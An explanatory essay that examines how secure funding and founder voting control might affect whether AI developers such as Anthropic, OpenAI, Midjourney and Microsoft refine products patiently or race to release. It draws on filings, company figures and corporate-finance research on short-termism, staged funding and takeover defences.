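# How secure funding and control affect whether AI companies refine products patiently or race to release

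## What do secure funding, secure control and patience mean for an AI company?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them as chatbots, coding tools and services for other businesses. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest any developer has reached. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and the developer pays for most of it before earning anything from the model. At a few companies, the people who supply this money also decide when the model is ready for customers. At others, the leaders depend on investors for the money, or on directors and shareholders for their jobs.

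A common argument holds that leaders whom nobody can remove, and who need no new capital, can refine a product for years before releasing it, while leaders who must raise money again next year, or who could lose their posts after a bad year, have to keep showing progress. A new model is the most visible progress an AI company can show. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, applies the argument to the image-generator company Midjourney, whose founder, David Holz, turned down venture capital. Sacra asserts, without testing the claim, that this let the company concentrate on its product instead of the growth figures that venture investors usually demand.

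The same reasoning appeared much earlier in debates about founder-run companies in general. According to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), supporters of founder control want to shelter founders with a vision from short-term market pressure, while the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large shareholders, warns that founder control can "entrench management" and blind executives to the need for a new strategy. Entrenched managers keep their jobs even when they perform badly.

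The argument conflates two conditions that a company can have separately. Corporate control is the power to choose a company's directors and decide shareholder votes. Capital need is the money a company must raise from outsiders because its revenue and cash do not cover its spending and commitments.

### Votes and ownership

An ordinary share gives its holder one vote and a claim on the company's profits. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, so whoever holds most of the votes can eventually replace the management. With ordinary shares, a founder who sells most of the company also gives up the power to decide who runs it.

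Multi-class shares carry different numbers of votes, so a founder can control a company while owning only a small part of it. According to Reuters, SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns Elon Musk's AI business, has one class with ten votes a share and another with one. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and only those 10 carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, with a tenth of the ownership. If the company then sells 50 new one-vote shares to pay for data centres, the founder's ownership is diluted to under 7 percent, and the founder's share of the votes falls to 100 out of 240, or 42 percent. Raising capital can therefore weaken founders' control, even when they start with a large voting advantage.

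These structures have become common. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that held an initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares on a stock exchange) in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. The figures come from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

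Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than most companies to secure its founders' control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its IPO, describes a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The percentage is fixed, so new stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg adds that each founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say in how to vote the share.

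Two other devices appear in the same filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, holds a special share that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has also issued non-voting shares, mostly to business partners. Amazon and Google hold such shares, so they own part of the company without helping to choose its board.

A trust does not protect founders the way a founders' share does. A trust or foundation that appoints the board may shield a company from its investors but leave the founders or chief executive easy to dismiss, because the directors it appoints could remove them. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic anyway, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Leaders have secure control, then, when they have enough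 votes behind them to keep their posts or no outside investors to answer to.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That duty gives them a legal basis for defending slow or expensive choices. But it does not give them extra votes, so it does not protect them from a majority that wants to replace them.

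### Capital need and runway

The simplest reason a company needs capital is that it spends more than it earns. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The $21 billion difference had to come from savings or from outsiders.

Profitable companies can run short of cash too. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, but the company has to pay the builder straight away. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the businesses of Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, while it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet more than covered the difference by selling $28.7 billion of notes (loans, which carry no votes) and $12.4 billion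 of new shares. It could presumably have built less. How much capital a company needs always depends on its spending plan, and some companies are much freer than others to change theirs.

A compute commitment takes that freedom away because it is a contract to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity in future years, whatever revenue turns out to be. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year under one contract, regardless of how much capacity it uses.

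A company with large spending commitments may not need to raise equally large amounts of capital, because its revenue may grow to cover them. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in July, while its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion over the same months. These are forecasts, and a company must still pay its suppliers if revenue falls short.

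Runway measures how long a company can keep spending at its present rate before its cash is gone:

runway = cash ÷ (yearly spending − yearly revenue)

A hypothetical company has $40 billion in cash, spends $30 billion a year and brings in $10 billion a year in revenue. It loses $20 billion a year, so its runway is two years. If it signs a compute contract that adds $10 billion a year to its spending, the annual loss grows to $30 billion and the runway shrinks to sixteen months. To get back to two years, the company would have to double its revenue.

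In practice its leaders have less time than that, because raising money is slow. If a new round of investment takes six months to arrange, they need something to show investors within ten months.

The contract also makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the leaders could cut $20 billion of annual spending in an emergency. Before signing, those cuts would have brought spending down to match revenue, and the company could have carried on indefinitely. After signing, the same cuts still leave a loss of $10 billion a year, and the cash lasts four years. Even a founder with 100 percent of the votes would have only sixteen months of cash without the cuts, because voting power doesn't affect these figures.

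### The four combinations

| | Needs outside capital | Does not need outside capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders are hard to remove** | Anthropic | Midjourney |
| **A board or shareholders can remove the leaders** | OpenAI | Microsoft |

Midjourney is the clearest example of a company with both secure funding and secure control. It became profitable within a year of its founding in 2021, without investors, according to Pillay (2025) in TIME. It is also far smaller than the others. Sacra puts its staff at 40 to 45 people, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft alone is worth about 150 times the $300 million that Midjourney had reportedly made by 2024. What Midjourney shows about patience may therefore not apply to companies that train frontier models.

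Anthropic's founders are protected, but the company still wants more capital. In November 2026 it priced an offering that included 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But he puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, far more than that cash could cover.

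Microsoft pays its investors instead of raising money from them. Its *FY27 Q1* earnings release records $10.2 billion returned to shareholders in the quarter to September 2026, and its finance chief expects free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to stay positive through the fiscal year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has no special class of shares to protect his position, so if shareholders lost confidence in him, they could elect directors who would replace him.

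OpenAI needs outside capital, but its investors do not elect the board that its leaders answer to. A non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that board. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, though he returned within days. His position was therefore insecure, but not because investors could vote him out. Investors influence OpenAI mainly because they could decline to fund it. When OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, it said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*). OpenAI did not name the plans, but the remark suggests that its managers expect public shareholders to limit what they can do.

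If the argument about patience is right, Midjourney should be the most patient of the four and OpenAI the least, although a non-profit's board might tolerate delays that shareholders would punish. The mixed cases, with secure funding or secure control but not both, are more informative because they could indicate whether money or votes matter more. But the companies also differ in size, products and customers, so comparing them directly cannot settle much. Their positions also change. Alphabet's founders have long held shares with extra votes, and until 2026 the company would have fit easily in the same category as Midjourney. Its recent sales of stock and debt make that classification hard to defend.

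### Three kinds of speed

"Racing" and "patience" can refer to release pace, capability pace or product refinement, which do not always change together. Release pace is how often a company makes a new flagship model available to customers. Capability pace is how fast its best internal model improves, released or not. Product refinement means repeatedly improving an existing product's reliability, design, cost and safety, before a new launch or instead of one.

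Two developers could each go eighteen months without a flagship release for different reasons. One might finish its model early and spend a year finding and fixing faults in it. The other might train three successively stronger models, keep them all in-house and use each to help build the next. The second company is racing as hard as it can, but someone judging by launches alone would misclassify it as patient.

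In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI take over the research that produces better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does the same. A company with that plan could delay every public launch without slowing its work on capabilities. Conversely, a company that often releases small updates to an existing model may be refining it carefully.

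A company can be patient about profit and still be in a hurry. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and in the third quarter of 2026 the company's costs rose 68 percent while its operating income fell 37 percent. Few chief executives without such protection could be relaxed about those results. In announcing them, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg's satisfaction at "velocity across the board". He was using his control to accept lower profits now in return for going faster.

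### What would count as evidence of patience

The best evidence of patience is a delay that hurts the company's business. For example, a developer might hold back a working model to fix a fault, even though customers want it and a rival has just launched a competing model. The lost sales make it hard to explain the delay as mere convenience. Long testing is also evidence, particularly if the company changed or withdrew a product because of the results. A long gap between training and launch is weaker evidence, since staff may have spent the time on something else.

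Leaders who keep a project going for years without revenue may also be showing patience, but entrenchment can look the same from outside. Some founders persist because they understand the project better than their critics do, and others because no one can stop them. Knowing whether they set a test that the project could fail helps to tell the two apart.

A missed deadline is weak evidence of patience, because training runs go wrong and chips arrive late. Herrera reports that Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 was below analysts' expectations, and that its finance chief attributed this partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft had more demand than it could serve, so it would have been wrong to read the lower spending as restraint.

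Statements of values are even weaker evidence of patience. Anthropic's charter commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and a company could sincerely hold to that whether it released a model every month or every three years. A more useful test would be to find a developer whose funding or control changed at a known date, and check whether its testing times and launches changed afterwards while those of its rivals did not.

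## How could funding and control change a company's pace?

The argument that insecure leaders hurry depends on their being willing to give up later value to make their company look good soon. They might not be, since investors could notice and pay less for the shares. Economists have disagreed about this since the 1980s, and some think pressure from investors does more good than harm.

### Hurrying when investors see through it

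Shareholders know less about a company than its managers do. If profits dip because the company is investing for the future, shareholders may mistake the dip for weakness and sell their shares too cheaply in a takeover. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, argues that managers keep current profits up to avoid this, and that the size of the problem depends partly on how much managers want to stay in control.

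Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that the problem persists even if investors understand what managers are doing. In this model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by cutting customer service that would have won loyalty later. Investors cannot see how much a given company does this, but they know the usual amount, so they subtract it and value the company correctly.

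If a manager stopped inflating earnings, investors would still subtract the usual amount and conclude that the business had got worse. So managers keep inflating earnings, which harms the company even though it doesn't fool investors.

In the model, managers keep boosting earnings until one more dollar today costs the company this much next year:

cost = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + π × a ÷ r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and a measures how strongly investors' forecasts respond to the latest earnings. Suppose r is 10 percent. Managers who ignore the share price (π = 0) have a cutoff of $1.10 for each dollar invested, so they accept every investment that returns more than 10 percent. If π and a are both 0.1, the cutoff is $1.34, and managers reject hidden investments that return less than 34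 percent. If π is 0.2 and a is still 0.1, they reject hidden investments that return less than 65 percent.

Stein also uses π to represent other pressures. It rises with the chance of a takeover and when a company has too little cash to invest without selling new shares. A cash reserve therefore protects managers in much the same way as a legal defence against takeovers. Even managers who only expect to sell shares later have a reason to improve their results now.

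Managers mostly cut investments that outsiders cannot see. A new factory appears in the accounts, so cutting it would not impress them. By the same reasoning, managers at an AI company would keep the data centres but might cut work such as extra testing or repairing rare faults, which outsiders can easily mistake for delay.

The model fits young companies less well, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." OpenAI's investors can hardly be judging it by its profits. But companies can also chase other results that investors watch. Aghion and Stein (2008) study firms that choose between faster growth and higher profit margins while stock-market investors shift their attention between the two. If investors in AI look for growth in users or a new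 flagship model, companies could chase launches as firms in the older model chase earnings.

A rich parent company may not solve the problem either. Stein's example is Analog Devices, a chipmaker that began financing small technology firms in 1980. Their losses did not appear in its own profit figures until accounting rules changed in 1985. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. This is a single case, and other things may have changed in those years, but it suggests that an AI laboratory inside a profitable listed company could face pressure from shareholders watching the whole group's earnings.

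### Money in stages

Venture capitalists usually fund young private companies in instalments. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with heavy research spending and few physical assets. Investors in those industries have more trouble telling whether managers are using the money well, and they have less to sell if the company fails.

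Funding a company in instalments gives investors power even when they have no votes. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) describes an entrepreneur who makes every management decision but receives the money in stages, so the investors still decide whether the business continues.

When investors pay in stages, the effect on a company's pace depends on the milestone. A founder who gets the next payment for launching a product will launch one. If the payment depended on a low error rate, it would reward refinement instead. Investors also have sound reasons for holding money back. According to *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018), paying everything at the start makes a project cheaper to run, but it puts more money at risk of misuse and gives up the chance to wait for better information.

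### What a share sale costs a patient founder

Suppose the founders of an AI lab own all of it and must raise $10 billion by selling new shares. They can rush out a model before the sale or spend the time improving it. Investors would value the lab, including the new money, at $100 billion after a rushed release but only $60 billion without a release, because they cannot see the improvements. Rushing does some lasting damage, so the lab would eventually be worth $200 billion instead of $210 billion.

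| | Hurried release | Patient refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the share sale | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Portion sold for $10 billion | 10% | 16.7% |
| Portion the founders keep | 90% | 83.3% |
| Final value of the lab | $200 billion | $210 billion |
| Final value of the founders' stake | $180 billion | $175 billion |

The founders hurry, even though this makes the lab worth $10 billion less. They still make more money because they avoid selling shares cheaply. The new investors' $10 billion would grow to $35 billion if the lab were patient, but only to $20 billion if it hurried. The founders would make more by being patient only if that brought the lab's final value above $216 billion.

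The founders' choice depends heavily on how much money they need to raise. If they needed none, they would own the whole lab either way and would wait, preferring a $210 billion lab to a $200 billion one. With the same valuations, they would still wait if they needed less than about $6.7 billion. If they needed $20 billion, they would wait only if patience produced a lab worth more than $240 billion.

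Sceptical investors would reduce the temptation to hurry but might not remove it. If they suspected the lab had rushed and valued it at $90 billion, the founders would still end up with about $178 billion by hurrying. The advantage disappears only when the valuation drops to $80 billion.

If the new shares carry no votes, the founders keep complete control, but every figure in the table stays the same because the new investors still own 10 or 16.7 percent of the lab's value. Control alone does not remove the pressure of needing money, but it lets the founders choose patience and accept a stake worth $5 billion less without a board or other shareholders overruling them.

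Borrowing would change the answer in favor of waiting. If the lab could borrow the $10 billion and repay $12 billion later, the founders would have $198 billion after waiting and $188 billion after hurrying. But lenders want payments on fixed dates, which a company without profits may struggle to promise. The example also leaves out rivals, who might take the lab's customers while it waits, and the chance that a bad launch would deter investors.

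### Tolerance of early failure

Funding can also affect which research a company is willing to try. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a choice between a familiar method and a new one over two rounds of work. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, while the new one has an estimated 40 percent chance, but one success would raise that estimate to 80 percent. A team that tries the new method first, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 1.02 successes in total, compared with 1.00 for a team that uses the familiar method in both rounds.

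If funders shut the project down after a failure in the first round, the comparison reverses. The adventurous team can expect 0.72 successes and the cautious team 0.75, so teams have a reason to stick with what they know.

Manso finds that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate or sometimes reward early failure, and to pay well for later success. A series of short contracts does this less well than one long contract, and in some cases cannot do it at all. Manso counts ending a start-up's funding as a form of dismissal, so in this theory long-term funding and job security both help encourage new research. But the threat of dismissal also keeps people from doing nothing, so keeping the threat can be better if idleness is a bigger danger than caution.

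Promising to tolerate failure may not be enough to get people to take risks. Bank of America once gave a team 25 branches to test new services in, with a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year, only 10 percent of the tests failed. Manso quotes the team's leader: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

A company could also pursue risky research and still release products quickly. Manso's argument supports patience with research that has not yet worked, which is different from delaying the release of a model that already works.

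### A founder's vision

Founders may want control because they disagree with investors about what will work. Goshen and Hamdani use the term "idiosyncratic vision" for a plan that a founder sincerely expects to beat the market. The founder may be unable to prove the plan's worth, or may have to keep its details from competitors. When the product runs late, investors cannot easily tell a temporary setback from a hopeless business, so they may close the company or replace the founder too soon.

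The main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company and wanted it to start selling cars, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland after the same dispute. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the most successful businesses in history.

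After investors lost patience with Ford, Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed, so the investors may have been right that it was ready. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that founders can be wrong, but they think a founder who owns a large part of the company is less likely to make careless mistakes. Special voting shares weaken that safeguard because a founder can then control the company while other people bear most of any losses.

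### Spare cash and weak supervision

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, takes almost the opposite view of secure funding. Managers like to run bigger companies, which bring them more power and usually more pay. If a company has more cash than it can invest profitably, they tend to spend the surplus on poor projects instead of returning it to shareholders. A company that pays for everything itself can also avoid the questions about its plans that it would face each time it raised money.

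Oil companies are Jensen's main evidence. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the industry's cash flow grew enormously. Demand then fell and the companies needed to shrink, but they kept exploring for oil. Estimates valued what they found at 60 to 90 cents, or even less, for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about, with Mobil acquiring a retailer and Exxon an office equipment maker. Jensen argues that managers often resist cutting back until a crisis forces them to, and that takeover attempts can create one. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of a takeover, though Arco restructured voluntarily.

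Accountants calculate free cash flow by subtracting all of a company's investment from its cash flow, while Jensen subtracts only the investment worth making. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was negative by the accountants' measure, but it could still have been positive by Jensen's if some of the new data centres will never earn back their cost.

Under this theory, a wasteful company could be fast or slow. Managers with spare cash might buy far too many chips and launch products nobody wants. They might also continue a weak project for years and describe it as a long-term investment.

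Jensen and Stein can interpret the same facts differently. Share prices usually rise when industrial companies announce more investment, which Jensen takes as a sign that investors care about the long term and managers have no reason to cut back. Stein replies that managers under pressure approve only exceptionally good projects, so investors should be pleased to hear of one. Companies also tend to cut investment after buyouts financed with large debts. Jensen would expect them to be cutting waste, while Stein suspects that they also cut some good projects. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what the abandoned projects would have earned.

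### The quiet life

Managers who are hard to remove may not pursue growth for its own sake. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied American factories after state laws made hostile takeovers harder. The protected managers paid their workers more, especially office staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation is that these managers preferred to avoid difficult decisions.

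An AI company whose leaders used their security to avoid effort would put off closing weak products or moving staff to better ones. It would also release new models slowly, which might look like patience from outside but would do little for quality.

The finding may not carry over to founders who run their own companies. The laws protected managers in general, many of whom owned little of the business. A founder who has spent years building a company may not want a quiet life, and one who owns most of the shares would also bear most of the lost profit.

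Sapra and two co-authors predict in *Corporate Governance and Innovation* that companies innovate most when takeovers are either unrestricted or almost impossible, and less in between. If they are right, gradually giving a company's leaders more protection from takeovers could reduce innovation before increasing it.

### Founders who prefer to race

Ford used his control to spend longer on design. Goshen and Hamdani define a vision as any strategy the founder believes in, so a founder could also use control to move faster. They also cite Steve Jobs, who in 1985 wanted to pursue his own plan for increasing sales of Apple's Macintosh Office products. The board sided with the chief executive, and Jobs left the company. With a majority of the votes, he could have gone ahead with his plan.

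An AI founder might believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain a lead that nobody else can close. That founder would see a year spent polishing an existing product as a serious mistake, even if no investor were complaining. If the founder has secure control, no director can insist on more testing, and secure funding pays for more chips. Mark Zuckerberg's willingness to give up profit for speed at Meta fits this pattern.

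Protection from dismissal can also make a founder less afraid of a reckless launch. In Manso's model, tolerance of failure encourages people to try research that may not work. The same tolerance could encourage a founder to release an AI model before it is ready, because the founder would keep the job after a public failure. Investors might be more cautious, and if the founder needed their money for an expensive training run, they could withhold it until the company had fixed its current AI model.

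### Predictions for the four combinations

The table applies each theory to the companies that illustrated the four combinations of funding and control earlier.

| | Needs capital, leaders hard to remove (Anthropic) | Needs capital, leaders removable (OpenAI) | No capital need, leaders hard to remove (Midjourney) | No capital need, leaders removable (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-termism** | Hurries before selling shares | Hurries most | Has least reason to hurry | Protects current profits |
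| **Staged funding and dilution** | Works towards the next funding round | Works towards the next funding round | No effect | No effect |
| **Tolerance of failure** | Explores while the money lasts | Prefers proven methods | Explores most freely | Explores if the board accepts failures |
| **Founder vision** | Founders set the pace until investors refuse to pay | Board and investors limit the leaders' plans | Founder sets the pace, fast or slow | Board and shareholders limit the leaders' plans |
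| **Free cash flow** | Investors question spending at each share sale | Investors and board both question spending | Wastes most, unless the leader bears the loss | Wastes spare cash unless shareholders object |
| **Quiet life** | Leaders can relax between funding rounds | Leaders cannot relax | Leaders can relax for years | Leaders cannot relax for long |

OpenAI's investors do not elect its board, so a fall in its valuation would not lead to a hostile takeover of the kind Stein describes. A fall could still dilute existing shareholders, because the company has to sell shares. Its non-profit directors could in principle protect a long research project from investors, or dismiss a chief executive who was moving too fast.

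Midjourney is a poor test of the theories about waste because its founder, who has no outside investors, bears most of the cost of a bad project, while Jensen's theory concerns managers who spend other people's money. Microsoft already pays out cash to its shareholders, as Jensen recommends for companies that have more than they can invest well.

Comparing Anthropic and Microsoft could help separate the effect of needing money from the effect of shareholder votes. Stein's formula cannot do this, because a likely takeover and a likely share sale both raise π. If needing money matters more, we should see Anthropic speed up its launches before it sells shares, whatever protection its founders have. If the risk of dismissal matters more, we should instead see Microsoft cut long-term work to support its profits.

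Secure companies should also differ more from one another than insecure ones do. Companies that depend on the same investors have similar reasons to show progress. When founders have both the money and the votes, the pace depends mainly on what they want, so one may spend years on a product while another releases models as fast as possible.

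## Are companies with protected founders more patient in other industries?

Economists have tested parts of this reasoning on thousands of companies outside AI. They measured things that patience should affect, such as investment, patents and share value, rather than the timing of product launches or the length of testing. They have found fairly strong evidence that stock-market pressure discourages long-term investment. There is much weaker evidence that founders with extra votes are more patient, and any benefit from those votes seems to fade as a company ages.

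### What finance chiefs would give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 finance executives, most of them at listed companies, what their company might do if it were about to miss a quarterly earnings target. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

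In another question, a company whose capital costs 12 percent a year could start a project of ordinary risk that returns 16 percent. The executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average if the company would still match analysts' earnings forecast exactly, but at 59 percent if the same project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share. Stein's model predicts this kind of choice.

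When asked how much value they would sacrifice for smoother earnings, 52 percent of the executives said a small amount, 24 percent a moderate amount and only 2 percent a large amount.

The pressure was greater in technology, where 72 percent of companies would delay a project, compared with 53 percent elsewhere. Among companies that were losing money, 71 percent would delay one, compared with 51 percent of profitable companies. But companies in which insiders owned a large stake were about as willing as others to cut spending or delay projects. So were private companies, although only 46 took part.

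Private companies may have different outsiders to satisfy, such as lenders. Seventy percent of executives at private companies said meeting earnings targets helped them avoid breaking loan conditions, compared with 27 percent at listed companies. An AI developer that borrows instead of listing its shares could likewise find its lenders as demanding as stock market investors.

The executives described what they think they would do, and only about a tenth of those approached replied. Still, executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies.

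### Private companies invest more

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 annual observations from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities.

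Managers might also respond slowly to opportunities because they want a quiet life. To separate the two explanations, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Listed and private companies responded to opportunities equally where prices did not react to the news. Listed companies responded much less where prices reacted strongly, while private companies' responses were the same in both settings. This is consistent with managers holding back investment to protect the share price.

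The study assumes that private companies face less short-term pressure, partly because their owners often manage them. These owners have secure control and no public shareholders, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The private companies were not slow, and an AI developer that behaved like them would accept lower profits for a while but also build data centres sooner when demand rose.

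### What happens to research after an IPO

Comparing a company's research before and after its IPO can be misleading, because companies often go public after a breakthrough and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, puts the sample at nearly 2,000 technology companies between 1985 and 2003.

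Companies might also withdraw because their research is going badly. To account for this, Bernstein used changes in the NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, in the two months after each filing. If two similar companies filed in the same year and the market fell just after the second filing, the second company was more likely to stay private for reasons unrelated to its research. NASDAQ changes outside those two months had no effect on later patents, which makes it more likely that the IPO itself caused the differences.

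Going public reduced the novelty of a company's patents by about 40 percent over the next five years, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change. Inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave, according to Andrews, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent. The companies hired new inventors and bought technology from other firms. Acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios and were better than the ones the companies were now producing themselves.

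One explanation is that managers worried about their careers choose projects that are easy to explain to investors. Another is that an IPO makes inventors rich and leaves them a smaller share of future discoveries. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), found some support for the first explanation. Novelty fell less, and fewer inventors left, at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore better protected. This suggests that secure leaders can preserve some ambitious research after a company goes public. But chairing the board gives an executive much less protection than holding most of the shareholder votes.

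A third possibility is that the company now has the money to sell what it has already invented. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) also compared completed and withdrawn IPOs, in 16 European countries. After listing, companies became more profitable, sold more per employee and operated in more countries.

If going public moves a company's effort from invention to sales, the company could even refine its products more. A less novel patent might describe a small improvement that makes an existing product cheaper or more reliable. An AI company could respond to an IPO by dropping its strangest research and spending more time on the products its customers already use.

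Even the loss of novelty does not show that IPOs harm innovation overall. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein points out that the study covers only what happens after a company lists. The prospect of an IPO may encourage people to start innovative companies.

### Two answers on takeover defences

Studies of takeover defences test protection from dismissal more directly, and two of the best known have conflicting results. In *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, Atanassov (2013) studied the same kind of state takeover laws as Bertrand and Mullainathan. After states passed these laws, companies incorporated there produced fewer patents than companies incorporated elsewhere, and each patent received fewer citations. The decline was smaller at companies with large shareholders, more debt or stronger competition.

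Chemmanur and Tian (2018), in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?*, studied takeover defences that individual companies had adopted. They compared companies where shareholder proposals to remove these defences narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. Stronger defences led to more innovation, especially where outsiders knew little about the business and where competition was strong.

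The two studies examined different companies. A state law protects every company incorporated in that state, including badly run ones that would benefit from a takeover. Close votes happen only where shareholders are divided, so the case for protection may have been stronger at those companies. The theory that innovation is highest when protection is very weak or very strong could also explain why the results differ, if the companies began with different levels of protection.

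Both studies suggest that competition makes protection less harmful or more useful. Rivals can keep a secure manager from becoming lazy. But in AI, those rivals may also push a secure founder to release models sooner.

### Do extra votes protect founders?

Dual-class shares look like a stronger defence than either of these. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, reviewed the research for the European Corporate Governance Institute and added new data on 3,290 American IPOs. The proportion with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. Jay Ritter's higher figure for 2025 covers a different set of companies. Until 2014, technology companies were no more likely than others to list with unequal votes, but most of those that have listed since 2020 have done so.

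The extra votes in a dual-class company do not always belong to a founder. Adams and Ferreira describe research by Field and Lowry on American IPOs from 1988 to 2017, in which only about a third of dual-class companies were founder firms. A parent company held the special shares at 22 percent of the dual-class companies, and the chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60 percent. Many comparisons of dual-class and ordinary companies therefore provide little evidence about secure founders.

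Chief executives of dual-class companies do not clearly keep their jobs longer either. Adams and Ferreira find that founders who were running their companies at the IPO and later left did so after an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at others. These averages exclude founders who are still in charge. Among companies still listed seven years after the IPO, founders had kept the top job slightly more often at dual-class companies (75 percent) than at others (67 percent).

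Aran, Broughman and Pollman studied 79 dual-class companies with venture funding and matched each to two ordinary ones. The typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. But this was entirely because other firms bought the ordinary companies twice as often. Apart from acquisitions, chief executives left at about the same rate in both groups, and poor performance explained a similar share of departures.

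A founder who holds most of the votes can still choose to leave, so similar tenure does not mean that the votes have no effect. Adams and Ferreira suggest that researchers study how much influence founders have while in charge, rather than how long they stay.

In their review, one hint comes from an older study of 142 established American companies that switched from ordinary to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Over the three years after the switch, insiders' ownership fell by five percentage points while their share of the votes rose by thirteen. At companies where insiders sold a meaningful stake, investment and profitability rose relative to the industry, and earnings became more volatile. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, who did the study, think these owners had been cautious because so much of their wealth was in one company, and became more willing to take risks once extra votes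 let them sell shares without giving up control.

These companies chose to change their share structure, so they might have invested more anyway. If the explanation is right, control made their owners bolder, which could as easily lead them to speed up as to slow down.

### A benefit that fades with age

Investors seem to value founder control most when a company is young. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar companies with a single share class. They compared Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the IPO year, the average was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14 percent. After allowing for other differences, there was still a premium through the sixth year, but it was a discount from the seventh year on.

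Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 received the initial premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership had widened. On average, this gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years as insiders' stakes shrank. Goshen and Hamdani's concern about special voting shares applies to founders whose votes increasingly exceed their ownership.

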